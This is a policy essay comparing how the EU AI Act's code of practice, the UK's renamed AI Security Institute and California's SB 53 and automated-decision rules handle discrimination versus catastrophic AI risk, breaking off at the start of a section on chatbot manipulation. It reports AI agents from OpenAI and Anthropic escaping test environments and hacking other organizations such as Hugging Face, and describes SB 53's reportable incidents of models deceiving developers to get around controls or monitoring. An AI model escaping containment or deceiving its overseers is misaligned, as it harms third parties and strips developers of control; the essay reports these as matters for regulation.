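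Critics also cited international practice. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note that legislators took Recital 110 almost entirely from a G7 code of conduct that asks developers to deal with bias and privacy. They, CDT and the civil society letter also cited the International AI Safety Report, whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the EU code's chairs. The letter quotes the report as listing biased output among well-established harms and describing new evidence of subtler bias.

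The strongest technical argument was that developers can fix some problems that their customers can't. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point to LAION-5B, a large public set of training images. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, which they could do only because the dataset was open. An app company that licenses a closed model can block some requests, but it can't inspect or clean the model's training images.

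Bias can also enter a model during training. CDT cites research finding that larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against people who write in it. If that is right, at least one form of discrimination gets worse as capability increases, which would matter under the drafters' own definition. But the research dates from before March 2025 and may not describe the models that companies sell now.

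### One biased model and 5,000 employers

Suppose a developer trains a model that gives slightly lower marks to job applications in a minority dialect. About 250 software companies build hiring tools on the model, and 5,000 employers use them. Each employer receives 20 applications a year in that dialect. A fair tool would shortlist four of these applications (20%), but the biased tool shortlists an average of 3.2 (16%).

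No single employer could tell that difference from chance, but across all 5,000 employers it removes 4,000 people a year from shortlists. An applicant has the same disadvantage at every employer that uses the model, whereas if each employer had its own unrelated bias, she might fail with one and do better with the next.

The drafters could reply that this bias isn't a frontier risk, because a much weaker model could have it too. The harm to job prospects also depends on how the model is used, and a hiring company could guard against it by scoring only the answers to a skills test or by converting every application to standard language first. The Act's rules for high-risk systems already require makers of hiring tools to look for bias.

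CDT doubts that the rules for high-risk systems would work here, because it reads them as covering only the risks that a toolmaker can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users technical information. On that reading, the rules would not cover bias that comes from the model. That seems too pessimistic, because choosing a different model is also a design decision, but a toolmaker has to know about the bias before it can choose differently. The code's third draft asked developers to document how they looked for bias but did not require them to share that information with the companies building on their models.

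A toolmaker could discover the bias by submitting the same application in two dialects. But all 250 companies would have to think of this test, and none of them could retrain the model. The developer could run the test once and correct the model for everybody. The developer's testing could also start sooner, because the duty to assess systemic risk began in August 2025, while the duties on hiring tools do not apply until December 2027.

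Toolmakers would still need to run their own checks even if the developer tested the model. A model that treats dialects equally could still produce biased results if the maker of a hiring tool instructs it to favor graduates of certain schools. So the drafters were right that companies have to test finished products for discrimination, but that is not a reason to skip testing the model.

Under the final code, the developer would have to put discrimination on its initial list. The bias in the example could affect the EU job market and has spread at scale. Whether it is "specific to high-impact capabilities" depends on the meaning of "specific". If the word means that only the most advanced models have the problem, the developer can drop it, which gives a company that prefers to do less testing a reason to choose this meaning. If a risk that grows with capability is enough, and the dialect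 research holds for current models, the risk should stay.

The drafters applied the argument about finished products to only some risks. They kept harmful manipulation on the compulsory list, although it also depends heavily on who deploys a model and what they tell it to do.

### What developers publish about rights

The drafters had used published safety frameworks as examples, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. According to the civil society letter, all but one of these frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. The signatories specifically criticized Google and Meta for omitting bias and discrimination. They were campaigning for a longer list of risks, and the companies had written the frameworks before the code was final, mostly to deal with catastrophic risks. Still, ALLAI concluded that the final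 code largely formalized this existing practice, naming the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, takes a similar approach in its template for new frameworks, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code's safety chapter. The template is written from the perspective of a developer "aiming to address potential catastrophic risks". The summary of another version, *Safety and Security Framework*, lists the four named risks under the heading "Known unacceptable risks". A separate heading covers processes for discovering further risks, and a developer could put discrimination there. A developer that followed the template would have detailed plans for the four risks from the start but would have to decide what to do about rights.

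Before putting a model on the market, signatories must send the AI Office a report on how they assessed and reduced its risks. ALLAI notes that the published versions may be redacted or be only high-level summaries. If a published report does not cover discrimination, readers may not be able to tell whether the developer considered and dropped it or never considered it.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

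The AI Office could not formally enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission said the office would still try informal "technical compliance dialogues" first. The EU's data protection board and its Agency for Fundamental Rights had both called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

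The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the office asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

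Virkkunen didn't mention discrimination or privacy. But she was summarizing the requests for a journalist, and Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Those questions could cover their whole risk assessment, including what they decided about rights.

The office next dealt with AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped their test environments and hacked other organizations. In September, a spokesperson said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission asked both companies for information. It later wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

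On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the law covers incidents that happened during testing.

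The office's early appointments and projects followed the same division as the code. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* introduced Professor Abate, an electrical engineer known for work on the "safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems". Mätzler reports that the office had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office's best-documented work on rights that autumn concerned finished products. In November, with input from the Agency for Fundamental Rights, it published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems will have to carry out.

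Some groups are concerned about both rights and frontier safety. The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the 2025 letter about rights. Uuk reports that in autumn 2026 they co-wrote another letter, which asked EU leaders to enforce the code fully because of dangerous cyber capabilities and loss-of-control incidents. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims instead of relying on self-declarations. Such checks would help with rights too, because a developer largely decides whether discrimination stays on its list of risks.

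On November 16, the Act's Advisory Forum elected Lazaro Cabrera, a critic of the drafters, as one of its two co-chairs for the next two years. The drafters recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years. On that schedule, the first review would fall in July 2027, five months before makers of hiring tools must start testing for bias.

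## How the UK's AI Safety Institute became a security institute

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Regulators apply existing laws to AI, and a government research body, the AI Security Institute, tests the most advanced models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and planned to test for bias as well as dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

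### The original remit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), set out four subjects for early tests: misuse by criminals and attackers, the strength of a model's safeguards, loss of control, and "societal impacts". The last included psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination.

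The institute could do some of this work after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people use it. It might also develop ways to check training data for bias. According to its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead the research on societal impacts.

The original remit therefore covered both rights and safety, but the institute was not a regulator and could not enforce either. It took no responsibility for release decisions and did not intend to certify any system as safe. If it had found that a model discriminated, it could have told the developer and ministers but could not have ordered a correction.

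### The announcement of February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, partly to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

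British ministers had classed this material as a security problem and made it a priority, but a month later the draft EU code listed it as an optional risk.

Kyle also said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", according to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). His account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the priorities for early tests. Freedom of speech was not on that list, so ministers were partly ruling out work the institute had never planned.

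Some press coverage overstated the change. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" as well as bias and free speech, and concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. But loss of control stayed in the institute's remit, and Kyle (2025) warned in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee that risks could come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

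### Where rights questions went

In his letter, Kyle assigned the issue of bias to two programs in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported new ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and work on "AI assurance" was meant to help organizations adopt AI safely. He did not say either program would test unreleased models.

In July 2026, the government broke up that department, on whose behalf the minister had promised to deal with bias elsewhere. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy and dealings with the institute were moving to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

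Enforcing the law is a job for regulators. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 whose remits touch on AI, none of them dedicated to it. Three cover most of the rights at issue:

- The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act against employers and service providers. The Human Rights Act, which it also covers, applies only to public bodies.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law wherever a company uses personal data, including when it trains a model.
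- Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online safety law, under which platforms must consider users' privacy and freedom of expression.

These remits leave gaps. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither connect users with one another nor search the live internet. The government was seeking powers to extend the rules to them.

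### Staff, money and early access

The AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff on a page written before the July 2026 reorganization. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said on February 4, 2026, that it had £17.1 million a year for all its work on equality and human rights. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published her evidence as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The budget had been frozen since 2012, with only a small rise expected in the next financial year. She called this a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation. The extra £120 million for the institute is about seven times the EHRC's annual budget.

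The EHRC also has few people to assign to AI. In June 2023, a minister said that 20 to 25 of its staff spent part of their time on it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Equalities Office* (2023). The institute pays specialists up to £145,000 a year, and senior leaders more. Ten specialists on that salary would take about 8% of the EHRC's budget, excluding computing costs.

Ofcom is much better equipped. Andrew Breeze, one of its directors, told the committee that it had about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. William Malcolm of the ICO said only that his office "can always use more to do more" but worked within its budget. The shortage of technical staff is therefore worst at the regulator responsible for discrimination, the main subject the institute gave up.

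The institute and the regulators differ even more in their access. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Stephenson and Malcolm told a member of the Joint Committee that the regulators could not approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but the ICO has no veto.

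Narayan defended this arrangement three weeks later, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said the institute studies models before release and helps developers reduce the risks, while regulators mostly check compliance afterward. Ofcom's investigation of X over its Grok tool, which includes whether X took proper account of privacy, is an example of such a check.

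However, the institute depends on companies' cooperation, and its access to their models has proved unreliable. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. The government replied that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

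The same month, the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had checked them. It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" that testing would continue but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent.

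Regulators, by contrast, see most systems late but can use legal powers once they do. Under a 2025 act, for example, the ICO is gaining powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses.

### Reasons for the narrower remit

Kyle argued in his letter that the change matched what the public expects of such a body, and that AI's abilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. A narrow mission also makes it easier to decide which tests to run in the few days or weeks before a release.

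Specialist staff are scarce, and some have turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work at the institute. Testing whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent takes secret knowledge as well as technical skill. Few other public bodies can do it, though many more organizations can check whether a hiring tool rejects too many women.

Much of the harm to rights also comes from data and decisions that the institute would never see. Stephenson described how the tax authority used AI to find people who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it identified, the people had not left permanently. Some had flown out of the UK and come home over the Irish land border, so the travel records were misleading. Testing a general-purpose model before release would not have revealed this problem with the records.

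The government may also have wanted to avoid political disputes, although neither the announcement nor Kyle's letter gives this as a reason. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which suggests that he saw such decisions as contentious. There is a good case for keeping the institute out of freedom of speech issues. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and many people would object to a body with close ties to the security services judging what a chatbot may say about politics.

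That argument is much weaker for discrimination, because an evaluator can test a model for dialect bias without taking a view on anyone's opinions. The government put bias and free speech together in one sentence, but they raise different problems. The narrower remit also didn't protect the institute from politics, since the White House still interrupted its access to models.

### What the narrower remit leaves out

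The main objection is that the public body with the best access to unreleased models no longer looks for a class of harms that can originate in them. The EHRC may hear of a dialect bias only after employers have rejected people because of it, and it would then investigate companies that cannot retrain the model.

The institute could help without becoming an equality regulator. The EHRC could design a bias test, and the institute could run it using the access it already has. Narayan's example of coordination in Britain was conversations between the institute and Ofcom. Breeze said that Ofcom also talks to the EHRC, and that a forum of digital regulators had carried out a "one-off project on fairness in AI". None of this gives the EHRC the right to request a test, which equality bodies in the EU have in some cases under Article 77 of the AI Act.

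The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* made a different criticism, focused on the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward military and security uses of advanced AI, and warned that these uses carry serious risks of their own, including cyber vulnerabilities. The concern is that an institute working closely with the security services may be less inclined to question how they use AI.

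### What the institute has studied since

The institute continued to study some societal impacts. In 2025 it published a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions, and its featured work includes an article in *Science* on how models persuade people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also looked at people's use of chatbots for emotional support. Beaumont has described AI's imitation of human behavior as a major fear.

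The institute's examples of its research areas are cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, "Human Influence" (the use of AI to sway people's views and reduce their autonomy) and "Societal Resilience" (how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors). None is about bias, discrimination or privacy. Summerfield, whom the institute hired to lead the work on societal impacts, remained its research director.

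The government thus split the old category instead of closing it. Research on persuasion and psychological effects continued, probably because ministers can describe manipulation as a security threat. In the 2025 announcement, Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Discrimination by a hiring tool does not fit that description, even if it affects many people. Kyle's promise that the work would not change proved fairly accurate for research on manipulation, but not for the bias tests planned in 2023. The institute keeps much of its research private, so it may have run some bias tests without publishing them.

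The institute's influence now extends beyond testing. On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control over AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham's proposed principles covered human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The last principle is broad enough to include discrimination, but his examples were science, medicine and keeping AI away from "bad actors". If the standards follow the institute's current research, other governments could adopt its tests and also leave out bias.

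### The renamed US center

The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the center to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center's listed tasks included testing models under voluntary agreements with companies, developing voluntary standards, and examining foreign AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence, but none concerned discrimination.

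Both governments removed "safety" from the name, but Britain gives its institute far more money. The US center was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual funding. Yet most leading developers are American, and the dispute in September showed that the White House can ask them to keep a model from British testers.

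## California's separate rules for catastrophic risk and automated decisions

California regulates catastrophic AI risk and automated decisions about people under separate laws, which different offices enforce. SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires developers of the largest models to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Two sets of regulations, one on privacy and one on employment discrimination, cover software that helps make decisions such as whom to hire. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in the state, so SB 53 applies to most of the leading US developers.

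### What counts as a catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

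The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a disaster meeting three conditions:

- **Scale.** More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
- **A single incident.** The harm comes from one event.
- **Conduct.** The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it evades the control of its developer or user. It can also qualify by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but only "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

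The law does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage. It also excludes lawful federal activity and information that people could easily find elsewhere. It covers three of the EU code's four compulsory risks in some form, but not the fourth, manipulation. It does not cover discrimination either.

### What developers publish and report

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces their risks, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages risks from models it uses internally. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, but it requires the developer to follow its own framework.

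A company's promises therefore become enforceable, so a company that promises less has less to violate. In September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control.

Every frontier developer must also publish a short report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. No developer has to report whether the model's errors differ between groups.

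Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
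- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish only anonymized, combined information.

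Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. Employees who assess these risks can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger.

### The rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its regulations in July 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The duties on automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027. Businesses will then have to give people notice and a choice when they use automated decisionmaking technology for major decisions about financial services, housing, school admissions, employment or healthcare, according to a summary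 on Mondaq. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes the choice as a system of opt-outs and appeals.

Employers can refuse an opt-out if they offer an appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision. For hiring, they can also refuse one if they use the tool only to judge whether people can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

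The regulations apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A manager's involvement takes a tool outside the regulations only if the manager understands the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the result. A manager who just approves every recommendation would not meet this standard. The regulations specify what the human has to do more clearly than the federal "principal basis" test does.

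A business must also assess the risks of using personal data this way. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses submit a summary and a statement that they completed the assessments. The first filings are due by April 1, 2028, according to another Mondaq summary.

The Civil Rights Council, a separate state body, wrote the employment regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2025. They clarify that the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's main law against job discrimination, covers decisions made with automated systems. Employers can still be liable for unintended disparate impact, although federal officials have been abandoning such claims. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. They don't have to test for bias, but whether they tested, how well, and what they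 did about the results can count in a lawsuit.

The Civil Rights Department enforces these rules. Workers and applicants can also sue, after getting a notice from the department that allows them to.

### A hiring tool that rejects 6,000 qualified people

Suppose that in 2027 a retail chain uses software to screen 40,000 qualified applicants, half of them women. The software rejects anyone with a recent gap in employment, and no manager reviews the rejections. It turns away 4,500 women and 1,500 men.

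The chain doesn't have to tell any office what happened. The privacy agency would receive a summary of the chain's risk assessment by April 2028, but that describes a planned use of data, not an incident. The Civil Rights Department would probably hear of the problem only if an applicant complained.

A rejected woman would have a strong discrimination case, because the software rejected 22.5% of the women and 7.5% of the men. The chain would have to justify its rule about employment gaps. A man who lost his interview because of the same bad rule has no obvious discrimination claim, but the privacy rules entitle him to notice and an explanation, and perhaps an appeal. If the chain doesn't provide these, he can complain to the agency but generally can't sue, because California's privacy law allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches.

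The Office of Emergency Services has no role in this case. If each of the 6,000 people lost $30,000 in wages, the total would be $180 million, below the $1 billion threshold. Even a $1.8 billion loss would not qualify, because rejecting job applicants is not one of the kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists.

### A model that helps with a cyberattack

If criminals directed a frontier model through each step of an attack on a payments company, causing $2 billion in damage but no injuries, the attack would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because humans supervised it. The law covers expert-level assistance only for weapons of mass destruction, although its opening findings mention malicious use and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking".

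If the criminals give the model a goal and leave it to work alone, the attack probably qualifies, and the developer must report it. The same attack with $900 million in damage would not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

| | Hiring tool rejects 6,000 people | Model working alone causes $2 billion in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Office the company must tell | None | Office of Emergency Services |
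| What the company files | Summary of its risk assessment, by April 2028 | Incident report within 15 days of discovery |
| State bodies that can act against it | Civil Rights Department, privacy agency, attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can victims sue under these rules? | Yes, for discrimination | No |

SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so the payments company could still try to sue the developer for negligence. Customers whose data the criminals stole might sue the payments company if its security was poor.

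In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

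Part of the gap came from a late amendment. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited some categories of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". Less than a year later, a model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems without causing the kind of harm the law covers.

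Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to other powers, announcing a formal investigation in August and then serving a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 15 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

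The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that interferes with a community's health or safety, and it has no 50-casualty threshold. It may therefore work better than SB 53 for punishing a dangerous experiment, but it doesn't require a report to the state within 15 days.

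### Two hundred deaths without an incident

Some harms fall outside both sets of rules. For example, a general-purpose chatbot might too often tell people with early signs of a stroke to rest instead of calling an ambulance. If ten million people asked it about such symptoms and one in every 50,000 died because of the delay, 200 people would die, about four times the number in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

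If people were harmed after acting on an AI model's mistaken advice about strokes, the developer would not have to report the harm as a catastrophe under California's catastrophic risk law, because it would not have come from a single incident or from any model behavior the law lists. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions would not apply either, since no business decided whether to treat these people. California's law on companion chatbots deals with dangers such as suicide, not with mistaken advice about strokes.

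A bereaved family could sue the developer over a defective product or negligence. But the family would have to know about the conversation and show that it caused the delay. Only the developer can see the pattern across millions of conversations, and nothing in SB 53 or the automated-decision rules requires the developer to look for it.

Legislators knew about diffuse harms when they passed SB 53. The Assembly committee described bias, job losses, the dominance of a few companies, and the danger that hospitals and banks could all depend on the same flawed model. The bill did not require developers to report on any of these.

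### Why the legislature passed a narrow law

Wiener had first proposed a broader law, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to take safety precautions before training a large model and to be able to shut the model down. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee the rules. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offenses.

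Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. SB 53 kept the focus on large models and dropped most of SB 1047's controls, although his objection could have led to a law covering both the models and their uses.

The legislature's main reason for limiting SB 53's scope came from an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto. The group advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that each kind of conduct in SB 53 had previously required expert knowledge. By that standard, hiring discrimination is an old problem that existing civil-rights law is naturally suited to address, though the argument is weaker for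 a biased model that thousands of employers use.

Legislators also had a political reason to keep the rules separate, because adding rules on hiring or lending to SB 53 would have brought banks, landlords and most large employers into the dispute. Even without such rules, legislators narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. They removed audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for using disclosure instead of the technical requirements in SB 1047.

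The automated-decision rules also had their own legal basis. California's privacy law had already required the privacy agency to write them, and the Civil Rights Council was interpreting a law that predates modern AI by decades. Legislators did not compare one combined law with several separate ones at any single point. California often legislates on AI by subject and enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

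### Criticism from industry and safety advocates

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that a company's revenue was a poor guide to the danger of its models, a point the governor's expert group had also made. The three organizations cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. They also said that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive and that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days.

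The complaint about timing is valid where the duty to report depends on the amount of damage. After a large cyberattack, investigators may need months to establish whether losses were $900 million or $1.1 billion. The complaint about fines is less convincing, because the penalty varies with the severity of the violation and even the maximum is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

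Safety advocates think the law is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators removed the audits that would have given the state another source of evidence.

Much of the problem comes from using the same threshold for planning and reporting. A high threshold makes some sense for planning, because it directs developers' attention to the worst outcomes and they don't need to predict an exact number of deaths. It works badly for reporting, because a model that escapes and does little damage can reveal the same weakness as one that kills 51 people. California could keep the threshold for planning and require developers to report any escape or unsupervised attack, regardless of the damage.

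### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state AI laws by statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered onerous. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. Six months later, states were still passing such laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

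In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker version based on notice, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

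The main bill in the House of Representatives threatens SB 53 more than the automated-decision rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53, although obligations already in force might not count as "new". The bill would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for businesses that use AI, so California could probably still regulate a retail chain's use of hiring software.

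An earlier draft would have overridden more laws, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to a June document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The July version was stricter than SB 53 in some ways. A summary from Trahan's office (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and a federal power to issue emergency orders against developers.

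Senate negotiators have their own draft bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident rules that are at least as strict as its own.

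Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it sets a minimum standard. States could then keep laws with stronger protections. A court or agency might have to decide whether SB 53 qualifies, which would be awkward if, for example, California covered more incidents but the federal law set higher fines.

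## Manipulation by chatbots

Character.AI is a companion service where people chat with AI versions of characters such as a celebrity, a fictional figure or a therapist. Several families sued the company after children who used it died by suicide or came to serious harm. The families and the state of Kentucky variously described the company's conduct as a defective product, a deceptive trade practice, a danger to children and a misuse of personal data. Most people would call much of this conduct manipulation, but no claim in the best-known case had that name.

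### The lawsuits and the bankruptcy

That case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarized his mother's allegations in an order on whether her lawsuit could proceed. The court had to assume they were true, and no jury ever tested them.

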